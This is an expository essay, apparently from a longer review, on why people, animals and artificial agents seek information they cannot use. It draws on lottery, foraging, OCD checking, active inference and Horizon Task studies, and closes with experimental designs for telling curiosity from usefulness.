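Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, ran a similar task with 80 people. In each round, participants had an even chance of winning 20 cents. They chose one of two sets of five cards to watch turn over, one at a time, while they waited for the result. In the informative set, mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards a loss. In the other set, the colours were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which participants paid only if they won. They knew that their choice of cards couldn't affect whether they won.

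In the first experiment, 40 people chose the informative cards in 44% of rounds and gave up 2.9% of their available winnings for them. They chose these cards less often as the price rose. When the cards were free, people chose them well over half the time, which random mistakes can't explain. Their interest didn't change noticeably over the seven blocks, as it might have if they gradually realised the cards were useless. A second group of 40 chose the informative cards less often when the cards turned over more slowly, but price mattered much more than speed.

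Bennett and colleagues compared a model in which people value only useful information with one in which they also dislike every moment of uncertainty. The second model fit better for 37 of the 40 people in the first experiment. This is strong evidence that people want information even when they can't use it. It is weaker evidence that they want it to escape uncertainty, because the first model includes no reason to want such information.

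In another lottery experiment, a computer drew a prize from each of two lotteries, and each of the 257 participants could choose one prize to see early. They would receive the sum of both prizes whichever one they saw. Suppose one prize is between 100 and 300 points and the other is between 380 and 420. Seeing the first leaves a range of only 40 points for the total, while seeing the second leaves a range of 200. Someone who just wants to reduce their uncertainty should look at the first, but someone who wants to enjoy good news might look at the second.

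About half of the participants responded to both uncertainty and size, leaning towards the more uncertain prize and the larger one. Only 17% responded to uncertainty alone. When the lotteries were for losses, people tended to look at the smaller loss. Their desire to know wasn't strong, though, as they gave up few points to find out in a related task that required it.

A wish to know can also look like a different preference. *The availability of non-instrumental information increases risky decision-making* reports that people take more risks when they will get early news about the outcome, even if they can't use it. An observer who recorded only their bets would think they liked risk.

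### Why want news that changes nothing?

The simplest explanation is curiosity, meaning a wish to be less uncertain. It fits the people who looked at the more uncertain prize but doesn't explain why so many preferred to look at the larger one. *Curiosity or savouring?* also finds that people seek information both when they are more uncertain and when the news is more likely to be good.

Curiosity explains the birds' behavior especially poorly. We can measure information in bits, where the result of a fair coin toss gives 1 bit. A signal that settles whether a bird will get food gives 0.72 bits if the chance of food is 20%, but only 0.29 bits if the chance is 5%. As food gets rarer, the bird learns less from the signal and gives up more food by choosing it, so a merely curious bird should soon switch to the option with more food.

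The second explanation is that animals and people enjoy looking forward to something good. Good news lets them savour the reward while they wait. Bad news spoils the wait, though, so this works only if the good news adds more than the bad news takes away. Let *v*(*p*) be how pleasant it is to wait with a probability *p* of getting the big drink. A monkey should choose the informative colour if

½ · v(1) + ½ · v(0) > v(½)

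If the pleasure of waiting were proportional to the chance of a big drink, the two sides would be equal and the monkey wouldn't care. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* explains the monkey's preference by assuming that a pleasant surprise makes the savouring stronger. Its model then reproduces another result, in which monkeys most preferred a target that always led to informative symbols, followed by one that did so half the time, and then one that never did.

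A third possibility is conditioned reinforcement, in which the signal itself becomes attractive because food or water has often followed it. The same inequality applies if *v*(*p*) is the attraction of a signal followed by food with probability *p*, so we can't distinguish this explanation from savouring using the monkeys' choices.

The birds' choices are more revealing. If a signal for no food is worth nothing, a bird should choose a 20% chance of food with signals over a 50% chance without them only if it values a signal for certain food more than five times as much as a signal for an even chance. To choose a 5% chance, it would have to value the certain signal more than 20 times as much. It seems more likely that birds respond to how good the best signal is and largely ignore how rarely it appears. *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* likewise argues that a signal's value predicts choice better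 than its frequency does.

The fourth explanation is that wanting information is a habit, learned or inherited from situations where information was useful. In the wild, a bird that learns it won't get food can leave and look elsewhere. If the experimental birds could do that and quickly find another chance, they would wait only 10 seconds per meal with the informative option, however rare the meals were, and 20 seconds with the uninformative one. On this account, the birds mistakenly apply a good rule in a cage where they can't leave. This also explains why they tolerate such rare food. The attraction of the signal explains that only if the birds neglect frequencies.

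People may have a similar habit. *Metacognition of curiosity* suggests that people may have evolved or learned to want even useless information, because information is generally useful. In *An energizing role for motivation in information-seeking*, a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people were more curious about answers that were likely to be useful to them, even when their curiosity seemed idle. Some behaviour that experimenters call intrinsic may therefore be instrumental, with a use they didn't think of.

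Perhaps the most telling evidence comes from offering information when there is nothing to learn. In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, people paid an average of 1.06 cents for information about an uncertain outcome and 0.72 cents for information about a certain one. Curiosity can explain at most the 0.34-cent difference, about a third of the higher price. The rest looks more like habit or a liking for the signal. Uncertainty does matter, since all the monkeys in the study also gave up more for information when the outcome was uncertain.

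People may also seek information to relieve worry, since uncertainty is often unpleasant. But *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress* finds that stress doesn't change how much people want to know the outcome of a small lottery. This is only weak evidence against relief as a motive, because stress about something else needn't make people more worried about the lottery.

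No single explanation covers all of these results. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, notes that researchers have identified several motives for seeking useless information but still have to reconcile them with the idea that people seek knowledge efficiently. The evidence favours a mixture of motives in people, which differs from person to person. Attraction to the signal and a foraging rule that no longer works are both more convincing explanations of the birds' behaviour than curiosity is.

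### When checking doesn't stop

Someone who goes back five times to see whether the gas is off may not enjoy checking or even be curious, though they seem to want information badly. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that the gas is on, a fire would be as bad as losing 10,000, and each check is as bad as losing 5. When they glance at the stove, they notice an open tap nine times out of ten and never mistake a closed tap for an open one.

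The first check is worth 0.01 · 0.9 · 10,000 = 90, so they should make it. If the gas looks off, the chance that it is on falls to about 0.1%, and a second check is worth about 9. If it still looks off, a third is worth less than 1, so they should leave. The table shows how many checks they should make under different assumptions if the gas always looks off.

| What is different | Checks worth making |
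|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| A fire would be 100 times as bad | 4 |
| A check is 100 times cheaper | 4 |
| A glance catches an open tap only half the time | 4 |
| They stop trusting their memory after each check | No limit |

An observer who counts four checks can't tell whether the person fears a fire, finds checking easy or doesn't trust a glance. Even extreme fear adds few checks, because each reassuring look makes the next one less valuable. But if the person distrusts their memory and their estimate goes back up to 1% as soon as they reach the front door, another check is worth 90 again.

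Repeated checking is a common symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). In *Increased decision thresholds trigger extended information gathering across the compulsivity spectrum*, Hauser, Moutoussis and colleagues (2017) tested 20 young adults with many obsessive-compulsive symptoms and 20 with few. None had a psychiatric diagnosis, and the two groups were similar in anxiety, depression and IQ. In each game, participants saw 25 covered cards and had to decide which of two colours was more common. They could turn over as many cards as they liked before deciding.

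In the first ten games, a right answer won 100 points and a wrong one lost 100, however many cards the player had turned over. Turning over more cards didn't reduce the score, so a player who wanted only points should have kept going until one colour had a majority of all 25. The high-symptom group came closer to this strategy than the other group, even though they seemed to search too much. They turned over about five more cards per game and won more points.

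In the next ten games, a right answer was worth 250 points minus 10 for each card turned over. Both groups turned over fewer cards, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. So the high-symptom group responded to the penalty, which is hard to reconcile with a compulsion to look regardless of the penalty. But everyone played the games without a penalty first, so practice or tiredness may have contributed to the change. The points also didn't affect participants' pay.

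Hauser and colleagues fitted a model in which people keep sampling until the evidence for one colour passes a threshold, which falls as they grow impatient. In the free games, the high-symptom group had higher thresholds because their impatience set in later. The model describes when they stopped better than it explains why, because it sets the value of being right by the points and lets how much people mind sampling vary. Someone who dreaded mistakes might therefore look like someone who minded sampling less.

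*Increased decision thresholds enhance information gathering performance in juvenile Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder (OCD)* reports the same pattern in young patients, though it cites an earlier study with the same task that found no significant difference. *Indecision and recency-weighted evidence integration in non-clinical and clinical settings*, a much larger smartphone study of 5,237 people, links obsessive-compulsive symptoms to more sampling in the general population. It also examines whether people give recent evidence more weight. Someone who discounts earlier evidence may have to keep looking just to stay equally sure.

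Checking can also cause the doubt it is supposed to remove. In *Repeated checking causes memory distrust*, Van den Hout and Kindt (2003) had healthy volunteers operate a virtual gas stove. One group then checked the stove repeatedly, while a control group checked virtual light bulbs. Both groups were tested on their memory of the stove before and after this repeated checking. In two experiments, with 39 and 40 people, the stove checkers remembered the last check as accurately as before, but less vividly and with less confidence. The light-bulb group showed no such change. A third experiment with 40 people left out the first memory test, in case it had made the control group unusually attentive, and again found lower confidence among the stove checkers.

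Van den Hout and Kindt think familiarity causes the fall in confidence. After many checks, people stop noticing the details of each one, so the last check leaves a vague memory that they don't trust. Van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues (2019), in *OCD-like checking in the lab*, combined 28 experiments with a total of 1,662 participants and confirmed that the fall in confidence is large. They also found a small fall in accuracy, so the distrust is partly justified.

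Distrust seems to increase checking in turn. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* describes an experiment in which people whose confidence in their memory had been undermined felt more doubt and stronger urges to check. Van den Hout and Kindt suggest in a companion paper, *Phenomenological validity of an OCD memory model* (2003), that patients can get trapped in this spiral. The volunteers in the stove experiments were healthy and had been told to check, so the results don't show that OCD starts this way, only that a person can keep seeking information without liking the search or learning anything from it.

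The distrust also makes checking harder to interpret. *Joint contributions of metacognition and self-beliefs to uncertainty-guided checking behavior* finds that the more people distrust their own minds, the less their checking depends on the task's actual difficulty. An observer who expects an uncertain agent to check mostly when the evidence is poor could easily conclude that these people like checking for its own sake.

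### One quantity for goals and information

If agents can want information for its own sake, a reward function that covers only outcomes will miss part of what they want. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston, builds the wish for information into the agent's objective. Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015), in *Active inference and epistemic value*, propose that agents choose the plan with the lowest "expected free energy". The formula is roughly

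G(π) ≈ − E[ln p̃(o)] − E[D_KL(Q(x | o) ‖ Q(x | π))]

Here π is a plan, *o* is what the agent might observe if it follows the plan, and *x* is the hidden state of the world. *p̃*(*o*) represents the agent's goals by giving high probability to the observations it wants. The first term is therefore low when the plan is likely to lead to those observations. In the second term, *Q*(*x* | π) is what the agent expects to believe about *x* before the observation, and *Q*(*x* | *o*) is what it would believe afterward. *D*_KL measures how far apart these beliefs are, so its average is the information the agent expects to gain. Because of the minus sign, more information makes a plan better.

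According to Friston and colleagues, an agent like this explores until it has nothing more to learn, then pursues its goals. It will also seek information it can't use. Learning which of two equally likely answers is true is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, which is enough to make up for an observation that is half as probable under *p̃*.

This seems to explain the monkeys, but a monkey would find out how much water it is getting anyway, when the water arrives. The informative colour only lets it find out a few seconds sooner. Whether the theory predicts a preference for that colour depends on how the agent plans, as *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) helps to show. In the basic version of the theory, the agent plans as if it won't update its beliefs along the way. It therefore counts the same information twice, once from the symbol and once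 from the water, and prefers the informative colour. In a later, "sophisticated" version, the agent foresees that the symbol will leave it nothing to learn from the water. It then expects the same total information from both colours, so it would need some extra reason to want the information early, such as the dislike of prolonged uncertainty in Bennett and colleagues' model.

Critics have also questioned where the information term comes from. Active inference is based on the free energy principle, which holds that living things act to keep a quantity called variational free energy low. This quantity is lower when the agent's beliefs explain its observations well, and higher when the agent has to change its beliefs a lot to explain them. Proponents usually argue that an agent that keeps free energy low now should also choose plans that will keep it low in future, and that expected free energy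 measures how well a plan does this.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, argue that it doesn't. They carry the original formula over to the future as directly as they can and compare the result, *F*, with *G*:

F(π) = E[ln Q(x | o) − ln p̃(o, x)]

G(π) = E[ln Q(x | π) − ln p̃(o, x)]

The only difference is that *F* uses the agent's beliefs after the observation and *G* uses its beliefs before. Subtracting one from the other leaves

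F(π) − G(π) = E[ln Q(x | o) − ln Q(x | π)]

which is exactly the expected information gain. So *G* is *F* with a reward for information added. *F* on its own penalises changes of belief, just as free energy does in the present, and an agent that minimised it would pursue its goals while learning as little as possible. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the wish to explore is in the theory because its developers put it there.

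They propose a different objective, the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it wants, which keeps the information term and has a clearer justification. *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?* (Ortega and Braun, 2015), a commentary on Friston and colleagues' paper, offers another reading, in which such terms can represent the cost of processing information. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) shows that in practice the information term discourages exploration under some definitions of the agent's beliefs, and describes an agent that chose "down" almost every time.

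Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) come closest to a reply in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*. They show that an agent can minimise ordinary free energy and still seek information if its model of the world includes suitable "epistemic priors". One such prior assigns higher probability to observations from which the agent would learn more. Minimising free energy then amounts to minimising the expected value of *G* plus a penalty for changing beliefs. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to agents that also learn how their world works.

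This answers the complaint that planning needs a different formula from perception, but it doesn't really answer Millidge and colleagues' main point. Nuijten and colleagues chose the priors to produce the information term, so one can still ask why an agent should have those priors.

Nuijten and colleagues tested the priors in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue elsewhere that shows which arm it is. With the priors, the agent visited the cue in all 200 runs and always found the reward. Two versions without them never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time. But an agent doesn't need to value information for its own sake to do well here. One that planned like the agent in the tiger problem would visit the cue just to get the reward. The two versions failed because they couldn't anticipate how the cue would help them. In a larger maze, where the agent saw the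 key and the door as it moved around, it succeeded 89% of the time both with the priors and in one of the versions without them.

Wei's analysis suggests that the information term helps because a planner that ignores its own future learning undervalues information, and a bonus for information partly corrects this. Under certain assumptions, Wei proves a tighter limit on how far an agent with this bonus can fall short of the best reward-seeking one. Used this way, the term approximates instrumental information-seeking, even though information has value in itself in the formula.

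Wei assumes that the agent's preferences are strong enough. If they are too weak, the agent may collect information at the expense of its goals. The information term has a fixed weight in *G*, so the model represents greater curiosity and weaker preferences in the same way. An observer who uses the model to explain why someone pays for lottery news can't tell from the payment alone whether that person is unusually curious or cares unusually little about money.

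## Which experiments can tell exploration from preference?

A single payment for a peek doesn't reveal why the agent paid, but several payments under different conditions can. In the two-box example, let the most that the agent will pay to peek be

k + λ·H + a·q·g

Here *k* is how much the agent values peeking for its own sake. *H* is its uncertainty in bits, which is 1 when the boxes are equally likely and 0 when it knows the answer, and λ is how much it values each bit of information. As before, *q* is the chance that its best guess is wrong and *g* is how much it values the prize. *a* is 1 if the agent can still act on what it sees and 0 if it can't.

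An agent with *k* = 0.5, λ = 2 and *g* = 10 that has no idea where the prize is will pay up to 0.5 + 2 + 5 = 7.5 to peek. If it has to choose its box before peeking, it will pay at most 2.5, because the answer can no longer help it. If it already knows where the prize is, it will pay at most 0.5. Subtraction gives the strength of each motive, which is 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 for usefulness, 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 for curiosity, and the remaining 0.5 for the liking.

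Telling the agent the answer, instead of having it choose a box early, removes both its curiosity and the information's usefulness. The price it pays would fall from 7.5 to 0.5, so the observer would learn that the agent mostly wanted information, but not whether it was curious or wanted the prize. A purely curious agent with λ = 7 and no interest in the prize would show the same fall as an agent with no curiosity and a prize worth 14. When they have to choose a box first, the curious agent still pays 7.5 and the other pays 0.5.

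Making the agent partly certain doesn't reliably separate curiosity from prize-seeking either. At *p* = 0.9 the curious agent would pay about 3.8 and the prize-seeker 1.9, but only if curiosity grows with the number of bits. If it grew in proportion to *q*, the two would pay the same at every level of uncertainty.

If agents had to pay whatever price they named for a peek, they would be tempted to name a low one. Experimenters therefore usually draw a price at random and let the agent peek for that price if it is no higher than the one the agent named, so the agent gains nothing by naming a false price. With an animal, the experimenter can vary how much it must give up to peek and find the amount at which it peeks half the time.

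The wait also has to be the same length in every version. The agent will see where the prize is when it opens a box, so λ measures what it gives up to find out sooner. Another useful test uses an agent that has already chosen and knows the answer. By the formula, it should give up 0.5 to peek. If it doesn't, having to choose early has changed how much it likes peeking.

### The Horizon Task

The Horizon Task is the best-known experiment that varies how useful information is. Wilson, Geana and colleagues introduced it in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (2014). Participants choose repeatedly between two slot machines and try to win as many points as possible.

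In an ordinary task of this kind, people mostly play the machine that has paid well, so they learn a lot about the better machine and little about the worse one. Their own choices therefore make reward and information correlated. Someone who then avoids the less familiar machine may dislike the unknown or may just remember that it paid badly.

Wilson and colleagues avoided this by dictating the first four plays of each game. In some games, participants had to play one machine once and the other three times, and in the rest they had to play each machine twice. The machines' average payouts changed from game to game, and individual payouts varied around the average with a standard deviation of 8 points. How much a participant knew about a machine therefore didn't depend on how well it paid.

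After the dictated plays, participants knew whether they had one free choice or six. As *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains, only those with six could use what they learned from one choice in a later one. The single-choice games also provide a baseline for how much each person likes or dislikes ambiguity and how variable their choices are when exploring has no benefit.

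To see how the number of choices matters, suppose the familiar machine gives 50 points on average. The unfamiliar one is equally likely to average 30 or 56, and for simplicity one play reveals which. Its expected score on that play is 43, 7 points less than the familiar machine's. With one free choice, a participant who only wants points should stay with the familiar machine. With six, trying the unfamiliar machine first has a half chance of revealing that it gives 6 more points on each of the five remaining plays. That chance is worth ½ · 5 · 6 = 15 points, so trying the machine gains 8 points overall. A participant who valued playing an unfamiliar machine for its own sake at more than 7 points would choose it in both kinds of game.

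In the formula for peeking, *a* is 0 for a single-choice game. The comparison therefore isolates usefulness, but it doesn't separate curiosity from liking, since both are present however long the game is.

Researchers usually analyse only the first free choice, because later ones bring the entanglement back. They fit a version of the Boltzmann rule, roughly

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + A·ΔI + B) / σ))

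Δ*R* is how many more points the left machine has paid on average. Δ*I* is 1 if the left machine is the less familiar one, −1 if the right one is, and 0 if they are equally familiar. *B* is any bias towards one side. *A* is the information bonus, so a person with *A* = 5 treats the less familiar machine as if it had paid 5 points more on average. σ is the noise in the person's choices. Directed exploration is the rise in *A* from short games to long ones, and random exploration is the rise in σ.

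Wilson and colleagues found that when people had more choices left to make, they leaned more towards the less familiar machine and their choices were noisier.

Other studies support the distinction. In a related task, *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* reports that people with more choices left to make picked the best-looking option less often and options they knew less about more often. Both effect sizes were about 0.8. Magnetic stimulation of a region at the front of the brain affects directed but not random exploration, according to *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random*. If the two were a single habit of careless choosing, stimulation would probably have changed both.

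An observer needs the short games to rule out a preference for the unknown. When the machines take points away instead of awarding them, people choose the less familiar machine more often in both short and long games, but the difference between short and long games stays the same. Someone who saw only the long games would wrongly conclude that losses make people explore more. Unlike people, rats in a maze version of the task explore less when more choices remain, so we can't assume that every animal treats a longer game as a reason to learn.

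### Can the task measure one person's exploration?

Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, had 175 people do the Horizon Task and two other slot-machine tasks twice, six weeks apart. Both times, people on average leaned more towards the less familiar machine in the Horizon Task's long games than in its short ones, but those with the larger shifts the first time didn't reliably have them the second time. The task's score for directed exploration had a reliability of only 0.30, where 1 is perfect consistency, compared with about 0.51 for the equivalent score in each of the other tasks. It also correlated only weakly with those two scores (0.12 and 0.17).

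Part of the trouble is that the score is a difference between two measurements. If two scores vary equally, each has reliability *r*, and they correlate with each other by *c*, the reliability of their difference is

(r − c) / (1 − c)

With *r* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5, it is only 0.2. Subtracting one score from the other removes what they have in common, including much of what is stable about the person, but keeps the noise from both.

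In the long games alone, however, Witte and colleagues found that people hardly favoured the less familiar machine. The average lean towards it was slightly positive in the first session and indistinguishable from zero in the second. People mostly avoided the unfamiliar machine in short games, and avoided it less in long games, where they could use what they learned. If someone's dislike of the unknown is worth −5 and they expect the information to be worth 5, they will look indifferent in a long game. An observer would also need to see them play a short game to detect either motive.

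A more serious problem is that exploring was often useless. With Witte and colleagues' payouts, trying the less familiar machine in a long game never changed which machine looked better. With payouts from an earlier study, it did so in 12.5% of the relevant games, and the new estimate was more accurate in about three quarters of those. Participants couldn't have known this, so they may still have explored because they expected to learn something useful. But experimenters who want to compare useful with useless information should first check that the useful information can change which option looks best. Witte and colleagues suggest noisier payouts, smaller differences between machines, and average payouts that drift over time.

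Their version of the task was harder for participants than the original, which may have lowered its reliability. It had 80 games instead of 160 and didn't keep earlier payouts on the screen, so people had to remember them. People with better working memory did tend to score higher on directed exploration, but the correlation was weak (0.16).

Exploration can sometimes be measured more consistently. *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures* reports correlations between 0.44 and 0.77 when people repeated 11 other tests and questionnaires. People may also have good reasons to explore differently. Earlier work had found that people vary widely in how much the value of information guides their choices, so Nussenbaum and Daw (2024) studied 163 adults in *Individual differences in strategic exploration may reflect rational consideration of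 learning*. Someone who forgets payouts quickly, for instance, gains less from an extra play and so has less reason to make one.

Results from the Horizon Task are therefore good evidence that people in general explore more when information is more useful, but they don't reliably show whether a particular person is an explorer, at least with the usual number of games.

### What each manipulation removes

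Other changes to a game can separate the motives without changing its length. The table shows the most that three agents would pay to peek. One only likes peeking (*k* = 7.5), one is only curious (λ = 7.5) and one only wants the prize (*g* = 15). None of them knows at first where the prize is, so nobody could tell them apart in the ordinary game.

| Change to the game | Likes peeking | Curious | Wants the prize |
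|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Someone tells the agent the answer | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The lid is about to open by itself | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent has to choose a box before peeking | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| The prize is worth twice as much | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| The agent has already peeked and nothing has moved | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |

Supplying the answer works only if the answer is complete, because a little free information can make an agent want more. According to a summary from the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) tested this by showing participants up to four coloured balls for free and letting them pay for more evidence. Some decided whether to pay after seeing all the free balls, some after two and some before any. Among those who had seen two, the promise of more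 free balls made participants less willing to pay if the two were different colours and more willing if they were the same colour.

Both reactions make sense in the two-box game. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the agent can get reports that are right 70% of the time. If the agent starts at 50–50, one report is worth 2, because it raises the chance of guessing right from 0.5 to 0.7. If a free report is already on its way, a second adds nothing, for the same reason as in the tiger problem.

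Now suppose the agent starts out 80% sure of the left box. A single report is worth nothing to it, because one contrary report wouldn't change its mind. Two contrary reports would make it switch boxes. This happens with probability 0.8 · 0.3² + 0.2 · 0.7² = 0.17, and raises the agent's expected winnings by (0.2 · 0.7² − 0.8 · 0.3²) · 10 = 0.26, averaged over all cases. So the agent should pay up to 0.26 for a report if it is also getting a free one, and nothing otherwise. An observer who expected the free report to be enough for the agent might conclude that it just likes reports.

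Letting the observation arrive whatever the agent does has a different advantage. The agent is still uncertain when it decides whether to peek, but it doesn't need to peek to find out. The transparent sheet in Bean and colleagues' starling experiment worked in much this way, because the birds could see into the sand without digging. The agent must expect the lid to open, though, and an animal may need many trials to learn that it will.

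An experimenter can make the answer useless but keep the uncertainty by having the agent choose first, or by offering the peek on its last move. Kobayashi and Ravaioli (2019) call such experiments "non-instrumental", and the lotteries with advance news in the last section are examples. The agent may still see a use that the experimenter missed. If the prize tends to stay on one side, for example, a peek after the last choice in one game will help in the next. The experimenter can prevent that by tossing a fair coin for each game and making sure the agent knows it. Choosing first may also give the agent a new motive, such as wanting to know whether it chose well.

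The immediate reward from an option can also hide what someone wants to learn. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* uses a task in which participants make many exploratory choices and get reward feedback only at the end of the round. This delay lets the observer study what people choose to learn about without the influence of an immediate reward. The main result is that people sometimes seek uncertainty and sometimes avoid it.

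Raising the stakes is easy with almost any agent. For each extra unit of prize value, an agent that pays for usefulness should pay *q* more for a useful peek, or 0.5 more at 50–50. But people may also be more curious about a large prize, or enjoy good news about it more. Raising the stakes when the agent can't use the answer shows how much of the increase comes from those motives. Raising the cost of looking is less informative. Every agent stops at some price, and that price measures the total strength of its motives without showing which ones they are.

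Repeated exposure reveals a liking for the act, provided that nothing moves between peeks, but it doesn't separate curiosity from usefulness.

### Which observations could be useful at all?

These tests depend on knowing whether an observation can help the agent, which is often less obvious than it is with boxes. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test that needs only a causal influence diagram, which shows what affects what. The diagram has a node for the agent's decision, one or more for utility, and others for facts about the world, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the agent knows that fact when it decides.

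The diagram for the two-box game has four nodes. The prize's location has an arrow to what is visible under the lid and another to the payoff. The agent's decision about which box to open also has an arrow to the payoff.

To test whether a peek could be useful, add an arrow from the view under the lid to the decision, as if the agent could see it before choosing. Then ask whether the view could still carry information about the payoff, given the decision and everything else the agent knows. In symbols, an observation *X* is useless for a decision *D* if

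X ⊥ U_D | (Pa_D ∪ {D}) \ {X}

*U*_D stands for the utilities that *D* can affect, and Pa_D for everything the agent knows when it decides. The symbol ⊥ means the diagram implies that the two sides are independent given what follows the bar.

The answer comes from tracing the routes between the observation and the payoff, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A node the agent knows blocks any route through it, unless both arrows on the route point into the node. Such a node blocks the route until the agent knows it or something it causes.

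In the graph of the two-box game, a route connects the view under the lid to the payoff through the location. When the agent doesn't know the location, the route is open and a peek could be useful. Telling the agent the location blocks the route and makes the peek useless. If the agent has already chosen its box, the only decision left after the peek might be what to do while it waits. No arrow leads from that decision to the payoff, so no observation can be useful for it.

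The exception matters when two pieces of information are useful only together. Suppose a note gives the prize's location in code, and the key is a random number in a drawer. The key alone carries no information about the prize. But the location and the key both have arrows to the note, so once the agent has read the note, the route from the key to the payoff is open. An observer who didn't know about the note might think that an agent searching the drawer valued random numbers for their own sake.

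Everitt and colleagues use the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their diagram, race affects which school a student attended, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and that affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. If the predictor is given the school, race and gender don't improve its predictions. If the university hides the school, race becomes useful because it carries information about the school. The same observation can therefore be useful or useless depending on what else the agent can observe.

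They also prove that no test using the diagram alone can do better. An observation the test rules out is useless in every model with the diagram's arrows, and any other observation is useful in at least one of those models. The test doesn't measure how useful an observation is, so the view under the lid passes even if the prize is worth almost nothing.

The stronger result for an experimenter is therefore a negative one. If the diagram shows that an observation can't help with a decision and the agent still gives something up to get it, the agent didn't need it for that decision. This holds only if the diagram matches what the agent believes. A gambler who thinks the colour of the lid predicts the prize has a reason to check the lid, even if the true diagram has no such arrow. The test also covers only one decision, so the experimenter has to make sure the agent isn't gathering information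 for a later one.

### When the controls mislead

An agent may not fully believe the answer it gets. Suppose someone tells the agent in the opening example where the prize is, and it is only 95% convinced. A peek is still worth about 0.6 to it for curiosity, 0.05 · 10 = 0.5 for usefulness, and 0.5 because it likes peeking, so it will give up about 1.6 to peek. An observer who assumed it was convinced would think its liking for peeking was about three times as strong as it is.

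The experimenter can address this by measuring the agent's belief separately, and could do so by offering a bet that pays 10 if the prize is in the other box. An agent that is 95% sure should pay up to 0.5 for the bet, and one that is certain should pay nothing. It is also better to show the agent what is in the box than to tell it, so the experimenter might leave the lid open. This helps people like the repeated checkers in the last section, who may doubt their memory of what they saw a minute ago but can see the open box now.

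The Horizon Task has a similar difficulty. A longer game makes information more useful, but it also offers more points in total and takes more time, and how much the later plays matter depends on the person's patience. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* links how steeply people discount future rewards to how they explore in the task, as one would expect if people explore for the sake of later rewards. In the slot machine example, trying the unfamiliar machine gives up 7 points and gains an average of 3 on each of five later plays. If each later play counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before it, those gains are worth about 11 points and exploring is worthwhile. At 0.6, they are worth about 4 and exploring isn't worthwhile, even though the person wants points just as much. Few people can discount points that steeply over a few seconds,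 so impatience on this scale probably isn't the whole explanation.

A better control would keep all the games the same length. In some, the experimenter could replace both machines after the first free choice, so that nothing participants had learned would be useful. In others, the screen could show what both machines would have paid on every play, so that participants would learn about the unfamiliar machine without choosing it. If people still favoured the unfamiliar machine as much in these games, the length of the game would explain their choices better than the usefulness of the information.

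Fading interest is also ambiguous, because an agent that stops peeking may have learned what it wanted to know or may be bored with lifting lids. In five experiments reported in *Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration* (Geana, 2015), people's ratings of boredom depended on how much there was to learn from a task and on what else they could have been doing. Bored people explored more, and some gave up points to get away from a boring task. When more interesting tasks were available, people rated the same slot-machine game as more boring and explored more in it.

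Geana argues that boredom may be useful because it pushes people away from a task that is rewarding but teaches them nothing. So boredom and having learned enough aren't entirely separate explanations for why an agent stops peeking. The experimenter can still test what makes it start again. If the agent resumes peeking after seeing someone move the prize, but not which box it went into, it wanted to know where the prize was. If painting the lid a new colour works equally well, the agent probably wanted novelty. An agent that ignores both changes may just be tired of the game.

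Habits cause the opposite problem. An animal that has found food by lifting lids a thousand times may go on lifting them in a game where it can't use what it sees. It would pass every test for curiosity, or for liking the act. One control is to compare animals that are in the same situation now but had different training. If only those that once needed to lift lids still do so, their history explains the behavior better than a general liking for it does.

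Psychologists also test for habits by making the reward unattractive, for example by letting the animal eat its fill before the test. An animal that peeks to get food should then stop at once, while one that peeks out of habit should continue for a time. An animal that likes peeking would also continue, so this test works best when combined with a long series of trials in which peeking achieves nothing. A habit should gradually weaken over those trials, but a liking need not, unless the animal gets bored.

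### Copying and resetting an artificial agent

Many of these problems arise because a person or animal can be new to a situation only once. Hauser and colleagues' card players, for example, brought their experience of the free version of the game to the version with a price. Experimenters can put different people in different conditions or vary the order, but then they learn about averages across people.

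A researcher can save an artificial agent's complete state just before it decides whether to peek, then run copies from that point. One copy gets the answer, one has to choose a box first, and one plays the ordinary game. The copies have the same memories and training, so any systematic difference in their behaviour comes from the change the researcher made. If the agent's choices are partly random, the researcher can run many copies in each condition. A thousand are enough to estimate the proportion that peek to within about 3 percentage points.

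The closest human equivalent to rerunning a copied agent is probably Wang and Wilson's version of the Horizon Task, in which every game appears twice. If someone makes the same odd choice both times, something about that game probably caused it. If they choose differently, the variation is closer to true randomness. But people may remember the first game or be more tired by the second. A copied agent has neither problem, as long as the researcher also restores its surroundings, including any files or notes it could have changed.

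Resetting the agent removes boredom and the effects of order, but it doesn't make the agent believe what it is told. It also doesn't remove habits from training, which every copy shares. If the researcher has saved versions from several stages of training, they can run the same test on each to see whether the agent began to peek when peeking was useful and kept doing so after it stopped being useful.

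Testing a thousand copies of one agent can show precisely how that agent responds, but another agent with the same design might have learned something different in training. To find out how such agents generally behave, the researcher has to train several separately and repeat the test on each.

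## Why do trained AI agents explore, and how well?

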